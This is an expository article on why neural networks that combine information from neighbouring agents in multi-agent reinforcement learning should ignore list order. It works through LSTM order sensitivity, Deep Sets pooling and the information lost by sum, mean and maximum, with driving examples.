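# Permutation invariance and order sensitivity in combining information from neighbouring agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

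## The problem: neighbours form a set but arrive as a list

An agent that acts among others, such as a car in traffic or a robot in a crowd, has to take its neighbours into account. When a neural network makes the agent's decisions, neighbour fusion combines the neighbours' feature vectors (short lists of numbers such as position and speed) into one representation that the network can process. The neighbours form a set, which has no order, but a program stores them as a list, and some networks produce different decisions when the same list is reordered. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, have designed networks whose output does not depend on the order, and have tried to find out how much order sensitivity matters.

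Suppose a car is driving at 25 metres per second in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. It is the ego agent, the one whose decision the network is computing. Three neighbours are within sensor range.

| Car | Position relative to the ego car | Lane | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m ahead | middle | 20 m/s |
| B | 15 m behind | left | 30 m/s |
| C | 40 m ahead | right | 24 m/s |

*Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019) gives its driving agent much the same facts about each surrounding car: distance, speed and lane, all relative to the ego car. Here the ego car is catching up with A and would gain by overtaking. But B is approaching on the left and will draw level in three seconds, so moving left now is a bad idea.

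The perception software might list the neighbours as [A, B, C], or as [B, C, A] because a rear sensor reported first. The situation on the road is the same in both cases. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) lists several everyday causes of such reordering in robot teams, including communication, logging, and robots joining or leaving.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

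Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a number, the reward $r$. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value of an action is the sum the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

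$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Some methods learn only Q-values and pick the action with the highest one. Others train a policy network to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward. The critic is needed only to train the policy, so the finished agent runs without it.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, so what each one observes depends on the others' hidden states, policies and intentions, according to the review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025). Many driving studies are simpler. In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, for example, Leurent and Mercat (2019) trained a single car to cross an intersection among simulated drivers who follow fixed rules. This is single-agent learning, but the car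 still combines information from its neighbours in the same way, and their order causes the same problem.

### Invariance for one car, equivariance for a fleet

A permutation is a reordering of a list that adds, removes and alters nothing. A list of $n$ items has $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ of them, counting the one that leaves everything in place, so three neighbours allow six listings. A function is order-sensitive if some reordering of the same inputs changes its output. It is permutation-invariant if none does. In the notation of Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), whose paper *Deep Sets* much later work builds on, invariance means that for every permutation $\sigma$

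$$f(x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(n)}) = f(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

The ego car's decision should have this property with respect to its neighbours. Leurent and Mercat write the requirement out for a driving policy, with $s_0$ for the ego car and $s_1$ to $s_n$ for the others:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, s_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, s_{\sigma(n)}) = \pi(\cdot \mid s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

The ego car keeps its own place in the formula because its role differs from that of the other cars. Swapping it with neighbour B would describe a different decision problem. Only the neighbours are interchangeable. If a policy gives "change left" a probability of 2% for [A, B, C] and 40% for [B, C, A], the difference comes only from the order of the list, since the traffic is the same in both cases.

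A controller that outputs an action for every car needs something else. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A DRL-based Multiagent Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Networks*, built one: a central unit that computes lane-change decisions for all the connected automated vehicles on a stretch of road. Suppose such a unit controls A, B and C, receives them in that order, and answers [speed up, hold, hold]. For the listing [B, C, A] the right answer is [hold, hold, speed up]. An invariant controller would repeat [speed up, hold, hold], and the command meant for A would go to B. The property wanted here is permutation equivariance: reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the cars' feature vectors and $P$ is a matrix that reorders rows, then

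$$f(PX) = P f(X).$$

*Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) shows that an equivariant function's output for any one agent is invariant to the order in which the team is listed, as long as it remains clear which agent the output is for. So an equivariant fleet controller treats each car the way Leurent and Mercat ask.

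A critic that scores the whole team with one number should be invariant to the order of the agents, at least when they are of the same type. Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019) argue this in *PIC* for critics that take in every agent's observation and action. Each agent's observation and action must be reordered together. Shuffling only the observations would pair A's view of the road with B's manoeuvre, which is a different event and may deserve a different score. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) combines equivariance and invariance in a single network, with an equivariant layer for the action probabilities and an invariant one for the estimate of future reward.

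Permutation invariance doesn't require agents to be alike. It excludes only the information that comes from an agent's position in the list. If B is an ambulance, the ego car should treat it differently, so that fact belongs in B's feature vector, which stays the same when the list is reordered. Liu and colleagues do this for mixed teams by adding a group label to each agent's vector.

### Number, order and relations

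Papers on this topic tend to mention three difficulties together, often in the same sentence, but a method can solve one without addressing the others.

The number of neighbours varies, as when C leaves sensor range and two lorries enter it, but an ordinary feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs. Hu and colleagues observe that centralised training methods typically assume a fixed set of agents, while real populations fluctuate.

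Then there is the arbitrary order, which would remain a problem even if every car always had exactly three neighbours.

Finally, the relations between agents matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, adopt a definition under which road users interact when the possibility that they are heading for the same space at the same time observably influences their behaviour. In the motorway scene, A might itself pull out to the left, into B's path, and B would then brake. The ego car's best move depends on this interaction, but if each neighbour is described only relative to the ego car, the network has to infer how A and B affect each other. An adjacency matrix, a table of which agents are connected to which, can supply such relations directly. Dong and colleagues use one with a 1 wherever two vehicles are linked, for instance by a sensor or by radio.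 When the cars change places in the list, the matrix's rows and columns have to change places with them, so that $G$ becomes $PGP^{\top}$, or the links will attach to the wrong cars.

### Concatenation and the appeal of the LSTM

The simplest way to combine information from neighbours is to concatenate the agents' vectors into one long input vector. This requires a fixed number of agents, because the input vector has a set length, and a fixed order, because each position in it has its own weights.

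A single artificial neuron that receives only the three speeds $v_1, v_2, v_3$ and computes $w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + w_3 v_3$ can show the effect. With weights 1, 0 and −1, the result is 20 − 24 = −4 for [A, B, C] and 30 − 20 = 10 for [B, C, A]. If the neuron then replaces negative values with zero, as many do, it outputs 0 for the first listing and 10 for the second. Swapping the first two cars changes the sum by $(w_1 - w_2)(v_2 - v_1)$, which is zero for all speeds only if the two weights are equal. If all three weights are equal, the neuron computes a multiple of the plain sum, which is a simple case of pooling. A large network with unequal weights could still learn to give nearly the same output for every listing, but nothing in its structure makes it do so.

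To handle a varying number of neighbours, designers choose a maximum and fill the empty slots. One of the baselines in Leurent and Mercat's study takes 105 numbers as input, seven features each for the ego car and up to 14 others. Unused slots are filled with zeros, and one of the seven features marks whether a slot holds a real vehicle. The first layer has 128 neurons, so each slot has its own 7 × 128 = 896 weights. The network therefore has to learn about a fast car approaching from behind separately for the third slot and the ninth.

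Four agents can be listed in 24 orders, and 14 agents in about 87 billion. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that without built-in invariance, a model must learn separately for each permutation that the team's joint value is the same. This is the worst case, since a simulator that always lists cars by the same rule will never produce most of the 87 billion orders.

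The rule can also give each slot a meaning. In one of the input formats that Huegle and colleagues tested, the slots hold the nearest two cars ahead and the nearest two behind in each of five lanes, for 20 slots in total. Reshuffling the sensor's list then has no effect, because each car's position on the road determines its slot. However, the network receives no information about a third car ahead in the same lane or any car outside those five lanes.

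An LSTM (long short-term memory) seemed to remove the limit on the number of neighbours. It is a recurrent network, which reads inputs one at a time and updates a stored state through learned gates. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied it to the neighbours of a moving robot, and *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2019) developed the method further. At each decision, the state starts at zero, and the LSTM updates it with each neighbour's vector in list order. The final state has the same length however many neighbours there are. The program joins it to the robot's own data and passes the result to an ordinary network that outputs an action and an estimate of future reward.

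Everett and colleagues had previously used padded slots, and their experiments suggested that training would succeed only with a maximum below about six agents. The LSTM uses the same weights for every neighbour, so its size does not depend on the number of neighbours, and they could train it first with two to four agents and then with up to ten.

But an LSTM reads its inputs one at a time, so, as Everett and colleagues acknowledge, the list "needs to be ordered in some manner". They feed in the closest neighbour last because they expect the latest input to have the most effect on the final state. Except when there are ties, sorting this way makes the complete system's output independent of the order in which the sensor lists the cars. The LSTM itself is still order-sensitive, and sorting by another criterion would give it a different sequence for the same scene. The LSTM therefore helps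 with the first of the three difficulties, the varying number of neighbours, but does not resolve the second.

### Order among neighbours and order in time

LSTMs are known for working well on data in which order carries information, such as sentences and recordings of movement. Some traffic data is like this too. Over the last two seconds car B was 25, then 20, then 15 metres behind the ego car, so it is catching up. If the order were reversed, car B would be falling back and moving left would be safe. A network that ignored the order of these measurements would lose the most important information in them, which is whether car B is catching up or falling back.

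Huegle and colleagues likewise distinguish temporal context, which may matter for prediction, from the order in which a network receives the objects at one time step, which should not. In a table with a row for each moment and a column for each neighbour, reordering the rows changes the sequence of events, but reordering whole columns changes nothing, provided each column follows the same car throughout. Many multi-agent systems contain an LSTM that runs down the rows, over the history of one agent, and that use is not at issue here. The doubtful use is running an LSTM across the columns, from one neighbour to the next.

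A method that ignores input order can still use order in time if each measurement includes a time stamp, so the distinction does not depend on the type of network either. *Order Matters* (Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur, 2015) notes that any sequence can be turned into a set by pairing each element with its position. For example, "I like cats" becomes the set of pairs (I, 1), (like, 2), (cats, 3), and the sentence can be recovered however the pairs are shuffled.

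### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Papers on automated driving commonly give order sensitivity as a reason for their design. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021), for instance, warns that a network may react differently to the same scenario when the order of its inputs changes. How serious the effect is and whether it explains the results that papers attribute to it are separate questions that need different evidence.

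Mathematical analysis can show that a network design is invariant for every setting of its weights, or identify weights for which it is not, but it does not show how far a particular trained network departs from invariance or how many collisions result.

Researchers compare fusion methods by training two systems that differ in the fusion step and comparing their rewards. Dong and colleagues did this with graph convolution (a layer that combines each agent's vector with those of the agents it is connected to) and an LSTM, and attributed the LSTM's weaker results to its dependence on input order. But replacing the fusion method changes more than order sensitivity. Their graph network also received the adjacency matrix, which the LSTM doesn't use, and the two systems had different numbers of weights. A gap in reward shows that one system worked better on that task, but doesn't identify the cause.

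The most direct test keeps a trained network's weights and the physical scene fixed and changes only the order in which the agents are listed. Thakur and Singhal ran their robot policies with the agents in normal, random and reversed order, and put the outputs back in the original order before any robot moved. Any difference in the chosen actions for the same scene then comes from the order alone. But, as they also document, a policy that gives every robot the same command passes this test perfectly, even if the command is bad.

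## Analysis: why an LSTM's output changes with the order of its inputs

What each neighbour adds to an LSTM's result depends on which ones come before and after it in the list. The equations show why.

Let $x_k$ be the feature vector of the $k$-th neighbour in the list. The LSTM carries two vectors from one neighbour to the next: a cell state $c_k$, which stores information, and a hidden state $h_k$, which the rest of the network receives as the LSTM's output. Both start at zero. Apart from small differences in notation, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, define the update like this:

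$$\begin{aligned}
i_k &= \sigma(W_i x_k + U_i h_{k-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_k &= \sigma(W_f x_k + U_f h_{k-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_k &= \sigma(W_o x_k + U_o h_{k-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde{c}_k &= \tanh(W_c x_k + U_c h_{k-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_k &= f_k \circ c_{k-1} + i_k \circ \tilde{c}_k && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_k &= o_k \circ \tanh(c_k) && \text{(hidden state)}
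\end{aligned}$$

Training sets the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The candidate is the new content computed from the current neighbour. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the cell state, the forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state.

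### Two neighbours, step by step

This example uses the smallest possible LSTM, in which every vector has one entry. All the $W$ and $U$ weights are 1 and all the $b$ weights are 0, so the three gates are always equal. Each neighbour is a car described only by a risk score, which is 1 if the car poses little danger and 3 if it poses more.

| | Order [1, 3] | Order [3, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Gates at the first neighbour | 0.73 | 0.95 |
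| Candidate at the first neighbour | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Cell state $c_1$ | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Hidden state $h_1$ | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Gates at the second neighbour | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Candidate at the second neighbour | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cell state $c_2$ | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Hidden state $h_2$ (the output) | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The two cars are the same in both columns, but the output is 0.88 in one and 0.78 in the other.

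To see where the difference arises, call the neighbours $a$ and $b$, and write $h_a$ for the hidden state after the LSTM has read only $a$. The final cell state for each listing is

$$\begin{aligned}
[a,b]:\quad c_2 &= f(b,h_a)\circ i(a,0)\circ\tilde{c}(a,0) \;+\; i(b,h_a)\circ\tilde{c}(b,h_a)\\
[b,a]:\quad c_2 &= f(a,h_b)\circ i(b,0)\circ\tilde{c}(b,0) \;+\; i(a,h_b)\circ\tilde{c}(a,h_b)
\end{aligned}$$

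The contribution of $a$ to the cell state depends on whether the LSTM reads it before or after $b$. When $a$ comes first, the forget gate at $b$ multiplies its contribution. When $a$ comes second, that factor is missing, but the LSTM computes $a$'s input gate and candidate with $h_b$ as the previous hidden state instead of zero. In the small example, the neighbour with score 1 contributes 0.54 to the cell state if it comes first and 0.79 if it comes second.

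### Discounting by the forget gate

Levy and colleagues expand the update for a list of any length and obtain a weighted sum of the candidates:

$$c_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( i_j \circ f_{j+1} \circ f_{j+2} \circ \dots \circ f_n \right) \circ \tilde{c}_j$$

Each neighbour's weight is its own input gate times every later forget gate. Forget gates are always below 1, so the weight shrinks as the LSTM reads more neighbours. With all forget gates at 0.9, the first of ten neighbours keeps $0.9^9$, or 39%, of its original weight. With all of them at 0.5, it keeps 0.2%. Everett, Chen and How put the closest neighbour last, expecting the latest input to have the most effect. The shrinking weights are a good reason to expect this, but not a guarantee, because a late neighbour can have a small input gate.

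In *SplAgger*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) calculated how strongly a small change in each input to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, would alter the final output. They found that earlier inputs had weaker effects.

### Dependence on the stored state

Removing the forget gate does not make an LSTM invariant to input order. According to the history in Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), *LSTM*, the original version from the 1990s had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing $f_k$ at 1. Stored values did not fade, but the remaining gates still received the previous hidden state, so they could respond differently to the same input at different positions in the list.

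For example, an LSTM might have a forget gate fixed at 1 and an input gate that is 1 while the cell state is at most 2, and 0.5 once it is higher. In the order [1, 3], both scores are added in full and the cell state ends at 4. In the order [3, 1], the cell state is already 3 when the second score arrives, so only half of that score is added and the cell state ends at 3.5.

Levy and colleagues tried the opposite change. They removed the hidden state from the gates and the candidate, so that both depended only on the current input, and kept the forget gate. Order can then affect the cell state only through the discount. In tests on language, where order affects meaning, this reduced LSTM did nearly as well as the full one. Its translation score was 37.0, compared with 38.2 for the full LSTM, and in one configuration it predicted text slightly better. The discount alone can therefore carry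 much of the information about order, at least in sentences. Comparing the two effects in an LSTM trained on neighbours would require measuring the gates in such a network.

The output gate also makes the output depend on order, though its effect is smaller. The last neighbour in the list helps set $o_n$, which scales the entire output, so the hidden state can depend on order even if the cell state does not. In the table, the order [3, 1] ends with the higher cell state but the lower output, because its last neighbour has the lower score and opens the output gate less.

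### A reduced example

The discount is easiest to see with everything else removed. Let the state be a single number that follows the rule

$$c_k = f\,c_{k-1} + x_k, \qquad c_0 = 0,$$

with the forget gate fixed at $f = 0.5$. The neighbours again have risk scores 1 and 3.

- Order [1, 3]: the state is 1 after the first neighbour and $0.5 \times 1 + 3 = 3.5$ after the second.
- Order [3, 1]: the state is 3 after the first neighbour and $0.5 \times 3 + 1 = 2.5$ after the second.

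If the car brakes whenever the result is above 3, it brakes for the first listing and keeps its speed for the second, even though the traffic is identical.

For any two scores $x_1$ and $x_2$, swapping them changes the result by $(1-f)(x_2 - x_1)$. This change grows with the difference between the scores and shrinks to zero as $f$ approaches 1. With $f = 0.99$, the two listings give 3.99 and 3.97, so the order affects the braking decision only if the threshold lies between those values. With $f = 1$, both give the plain sum, 4.

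### Sum pooling as a special case

The full LSTM can do almost the same. Set the $U$ weights to zero, so that nothing depends on the stored state. Make the output gate a constant, and choose the other weights so that the input and forget gates stay close to 1. The cell state is then approximately

$$c_n \approx \sum_{j=1}^{n} \tanh(W_c x_j + b_c),$$

which transforms each neighbour's vector separately and adds up the results. This is sum pooling. The match is only approximate because $\sigma$ never quite reaches 1, but it can be as close as a designer likes.

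Other settings remove the dependence on order exactly. Keep the $U$ weights at zero and the output gate constant, give the input gate the forget gate's weights with their signs reversed, so that $i_k = 1 - f_k$, and make the candidate a constant $\kappa$. The cell state then works out as

$$c_n = \kappa\,(1 - f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n),$$

and a product, like a sum, doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Such an LSTM could act as an alarm: a dangerous neighbour produces a forget gate near 0 and pushes the state towards $\kappa$, wherever it stands in the list.

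Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and Globerson (2020), in *Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models*, prove a general condition that covers both cases. A recurrent network's output does not depend on input order if, from every state the network can reach, reading any two inputs in succession leads to the same new state whichever comes first. Swapping two adjacent inputs therefore leaves the state after them, and all later states, unchanged. Repeated swaps can produce any reordering of the list.

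### Whether training finds such a solution

Training could thus produce an LSTM that ignores order. Vinyals and colleagues argue that order should not matter in principle for recurrent networks in general, because these networks can approximate any function of their input. In practice they found that it did matter, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation and the assumptions built into the network. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues likewise warn that training a recurrent network on data does not guarantee invariance, so they add a penalty for order sensitivity during training.

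Experiments on whether LSTMs learn to add give mixed results. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained small LSTMs to recognise strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An LSTM can do this by holding both gates at 1, adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. The trained LSTM learned an approximate version of this solution. It might add 0.99 and subtract 0.98, for example, and the errors built up on long strings. Trained on strings with up to 100 of each letter, it was still correct at 256. A GRU, which cannot both keep its old state and add the new input in full because its gates are linked, made mistakes even within the training range. Errors as small as the LSTM's would hardly matter with ten neighbours instead of hundreds of letters.

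Zaheer and colleagues got a less encouraging result on a task that is a sum by definition. They trained an LSTM, a GRU and a sum-pooling network of similar size to add lists of up to ten digits, then tested them on lists of up to 100. The sum-pooling network was much more accurate on the longer lists. An LSTM that had learned the plain sum should have handled those too. But they did not reorder the digits within a list to see whether the answer changed, and an LSTM could fail on longer lists for other reasons, such as the final $\tanh$, which flattens large totals.

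Both studies left the LSTM to learn the sum from an ordinary initialisation, whereas Beck and colleagues initialised it to compute something very close to a sum. They work on meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to adapt quickly to new tasks. Their LSTM combines the agent's own past experiences in the current task, and the order of these experiences does not matter for identifying the task. They set the weights of the input and forget gates to zero and chose the biases so that both gates output 0.9999. They also zeroed the weights that link the stored state to the candidate and the output gate. The LSTM therefore started out almost invariant to order, and they hoped it could easily learn to use order where that was useful.

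They report that "results were not encouraging." Even with a good starting point, the LSTM earned far lower rewards than SplAgger, their own design, which combines a recurrent network with an operation that takes the maximum over all inputs. The comparison doesn't show that the initialisation was at fault, since SplAgger also differs in its structure and takes a maximum where the LSTM takes a sum. One possible explanation is that training adjusts gates so close to 1 very slowly, because the slope of $\sigma$ is about 0.0001 at an output of 0.9999, compared with 0.25 at its steepest point. The agent's history in such tasks can also be much longer than a list of neighbours, which makes a running sum harder to use.

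### Missing information when every position supplies an output

So far, the LSTM has supplied one summary of the whole list, its final hidden state. A controller for several vehicles needs a representation of each one, and a designer might use the hidden state at each vehicle's position in the list. The LSTM baseline of Dong and colleagues does this, reading all the vehicles as one sequence and using the sequence of hidden states as the vehicles' representations.

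If such an LSTM reads in one direction only, it has a more basic defect than unequal weighting. For the listing [A, B, C] of the three motorway cars,

- $h_1$ depends on A,
- $h_2$ depends on A and B,
- $h_3$ depends on A, B and C.

The network therefore chooses A's action with no information about B, the fast car approaching in the left lane, and A might pull out in front of it. If the program happens to list A last, the same network has the information it needs. Training cannot fix this, because no setting of the weights lets $h_1$ depend on inputs that the LSTM has not yet read. A's own vector doesn't provide the missing information either if, as in Dong and colleagues' system, it holds only A's speed, position, lane and intended exit.

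Each of $n$ vehicles should take the other $n-1$ into account, which gives $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. A one-directional LSTM always omits exactly half of these pairs, so with six vehicles it omits 15 of 30. Reordering the list changes only which pairs the LSTM omits.

The defect also means that a one-directional LSTM used in this way can be permutation equivariant only if it ignores all the neighbours. In an equivariant network, A's output must be the same wherever A stands in the list. When A stands first, its output depends on A alone, so it would have to depend on A alone in every other position too.

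There are two common ways to supply the missing information. *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (2017), which trained teams of units for combat in the video game StarCraft, uses a recurrent network that runs along the list of agents in both directions, so each agent's representation draws on the agents before and after it. Xu and Veličković (2024), in *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, run a separate LSTM pass over the whole list for every item. Only the final state of each pass is used, so each output draws on every item, but six items take 36 steps instead of six. Both methods remain sensitive to order. Xu and Veličković note that the initial ordering clearly affects the final state, and in a two-way network, information from adjacent agents in the list still passes through fewer updates than information from agents at the far end.

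### The counting argument

Many authors also argue that order sensitivity makes learning slower. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving*, apply the argument to surrounding vehicles. With its premises written out, it runs as follows for six neighbours:

1. A program can list six different neighbours in $6! = 720$ orders.
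2. All 720 listings describe the same traffic, so the same decision is right for each.
3. An order-sensitive network receives them as 720 different inputs, and learning the decision for one does not settle it for the rest.
4. The program produces many of these orders during training.

It follows that the network has to learn one decision many times, and needs more experience to do so.

*Exchangeable Input Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates that for $m$ interchangeable objects, an invariant representation shrinks the space of inputs to $1/m!$ of its former size. This is exact only if no two objects are identical, since swapping identical objects produces the same list. For example, if each of six neighbours can be in one of ten states, there are $10^6$ possible lists but only 5,005 if order is ignored, a reduction by a factor of about 200. With exact positions and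 speeds, two neighbours are almost never identical, so the factor is $6! = 720$.

The gap widens quickly as agents are added. With twelve neighbours in the same example, there are a trillion lists and 293,930 sets. More generally, *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that invariance reduces the growth of the space that the policy and critic have to cover from exponential to polynomial in the number of agents.

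But these figures count possible inputs, and a network may need far fewer examples. *SPECTra* (2025) notes that having to consider all $n!$ orders is the worst case for a naive approach. An LSTM avoids this worst case because its weights are the same at every position, so what it learns about a fast car in second place partly carries over to fifth place. In the reduced example with $f = 0.99$, all orders of the same few neighbours give nearly the same result, which leaves little to learn separately. The condition proved by Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also suggests that fewer examples may be enough. Any reordering of six neighbours takes at most 15 swaps of adjacent ones, so an LSTM that has learned to ignore such swaps gives the same output for all 720 orders. Xu and Veličković nevertheless consider invariance hard to learn from data, because there are so many ways to depart from it. For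 six neighbours, the number of orders a given network must learn separately is somewhere between one and 720, and it cannot be found by counting possible inputs.

The program may also produce few orders, or only one per scene if it sorts the cars by a fixed rule. Duan and colleagues point out that sorting has a drawback, because the input changes suddenly whenever two cars swap ranks. If the program sorts by distance, a few centimetres of movement can turn [1, 3] into [3, 1], which lowers the result in the reduced example from 3.5 to 2.5.

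Without deliberate sorting, the number of orders depends on the software. A simulator that lists cars in the order they entered the road will produce several listings of the same arrangement if cars often overtake, and very few if they rarely do. When few orders occur, the argument about slow learning is much weaker, but the network is also not trained on the other orders. If the perception software in a real car then lists neighbours by a different rule from the simulator, the LSTM receives sequences unlike any it was trained on, even when the training included similar traffic.

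## Analysis: how pooling, graph convolution and attention ignore order, and what they lose

A pooling network sums its neighbours' features by design, so its output cannot depend on the order of the list, whatever its weights. An LSTM computes such a sum only if training finds suitable weights. Graph convolution and attention also sum over neighbours, using weights that depend on the agents and their links, not on list order. Summing can lose information, because two different traffic scenes can produce the same sum.

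### Encoding each neighbour and adding the results

If no reordering changes a function's output, the output can depend only on which vectors are in the list and how often each occurs. Suppose every neighbour is in one of ten possible states. A function $\phi$ can encode a state as ten numbers, with a 1 in that state's place and 0 in the other nine. Adding the codes of all the neighbours gives ten counts. Two lists have the same counts only if one is a reordering of the other, so a second function $\rho$ can look up the right output from the counts alone. Every permutation-invariant function of these neighbours can therefore take the form

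$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\rho\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(x_j)\Big).$$

The converse holds for any $\phi$ and $\rho$, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

In a pooling network, $\phi$ and $\rho$ are neural networks trained together. $\phi$ processes each neighbour separately with the same weights, and $\rho$ receives only the sum of the outputs. The ego car's vector $x_0$ is not part of the set, but both networks can take it as an extra input, which gives $\rho\big(x_0, \sum_j \phi(x_0,x_j)\big)$.

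Zaheer and colleagues proved that the form is fully general under certain conditions, a result now known as the Deep Sets theorem. If the possible elements are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a function of a set is permutation-invariant if and only if it has this form. For real numbers, which are not countable, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size and for continuous functions, where small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) gives a weaker version for real numbers, in which the form can approximate any continuous invariant function as closely as desired. This is enough for a trained network, which is only ever approximate.

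The proof for countable elements encodes the whole set as one number. Element number $c$ gets the code $4^{-c}$, and the base-4 digits of the sum show which elements are present. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues explain in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) why this is of little practical use. Neural networks compute continuous functions, but this code gives unrelated values to nearly identical elements. It also fails if elements repeat. For example, four cars in state 2 add up to $4 \times 4^{-2} = 1/4$, the same as one car in state 1. Precision also limits the code, since a standard 64-bit number holds only about 26 base-4 digits, enough for about 26 possible neighbour states.

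### What sum, mean and maximum lose

The risk scores from the LSTM examples show how the common pooling operations differ. Repeated scores count separately here, so {2, 2} describes two cars.

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Sum of $(x, x^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 4 | 2 | 3 | (4, 10) |
| {2, 2} | 4 | 2 | 2 | (4, 8) |
| {1, 1, 3, 3} | 8 | 2 | 3 | (8, 20) |

The risks of one fairly dangerous car and one harmless car have the same sum and mean as those of two cars of middling risk. A policy that receives only the sum or only the mean must act the same way in both scenes, even if it should brake in only one. The maximum differs between these scenes, but it is the same for two cars of middling risk as for four.

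Encoding the scores before pooling solves the first problem. With $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$, the sums are (4, 10) and (4, 8), and the means are (2, 5) and (2, 4). But no encoding allows the mean or the maximum to distinguish {1, 3} from {1, 1, 3, 3}. Duplicating every neighbour doubles both the sum and the count, so the mean stays the same, and it adds no new values, so the maximum does too. If $\rho$ also receives the number of neighbours, it can recover the sum by multiplying the mean by the count. With the maximum, the count separates {1, 3} from {1, 1, 3, 3}, but not {1, 1, 3} from {1, 3, 3}, which are the same size.

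Losing information can be harmless. For example, a policy that brakes for the most dangerous car needs only the maximum. A sum also grows with the number of cars, so with twelve neighbours, a network trained with six may receive totals far outside the range it has learned to handle.

### How wide the sum must be

The output of $\phi$ is usually a vector, and its length, called the width, limits how much information the sum can carry. Wagstaff and colleagues proved that, for sets of up to $M$ real numbers, a width of $M$ is necessary and sufficient for continuous $\phi$ and $\rho$ to represent every continuous invariant function.

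Sums of powers show why $M$ is enough. The sum of two numbers and the sum of their squares determine both numbers. If the sum is 4 and the sum of squares is 10, the product is $(4^2 - 10)/2 = 3$, so the numbers solve $t^2 - 4t + 3 = 0$ and must be 1 and 3. In the same way, the sums of the first $M$ powers determine $M$ numbers.

Computing the maximum shows why fewer entries are not enough. Suppose a sum-pooling network returns the exact maximum of any set of up to $M$ numbers. Applying $\rho$ to the sum for a whole set gives the largest number. Subtracting that number's code leaves the sum for the rest of the set, so applying $\rho$ again gives the second largest, and so on. The sum therefore determines all $M$ numbers, but no continuous function can map $M$ independent numbers to fewer than $M$ without giving some different sets the same result.

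However, a network needs only a good approximation, and for the maximum a single entry will do. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, use the formula

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_M) \approx \frac{1}{a}\log\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{a x_j},$$

which is too high by at most $(\log M)/a$. With $a = 5$, it gives 3.00 for {1, 3} and 2.14 for {2, 2}.

Other functions are much harder to approximate. For every number of inputs $M$, the same paper constructs a function on which a sum with fewer than $M$ entries has a worst-case error no better than always giving the same answer. For two inputs, this function is the gap between them, apart from a constant. Suppose the positions of two cars are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is between 0 and 2, and $\phi$ outputs one number. The worst-case error in estimating the gap is then at least 1, no better than always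 answering 1.

1. Cars at −1 and 1 have a gap of 2, and their codes add up to $\phi(-1) + \phi(1)$.
2. Two cars level with each other at $x$ have a gap of 0, and their codes add up to $2\phi(x)$.
3. As $x$ moves from −1 to 1, $2\phi(x)$ changes continuously from $2\phi(-1)$ to $2\phi(1)$. It must pass through the halfway value, which is $\phi(-1) + \phi(1)$.

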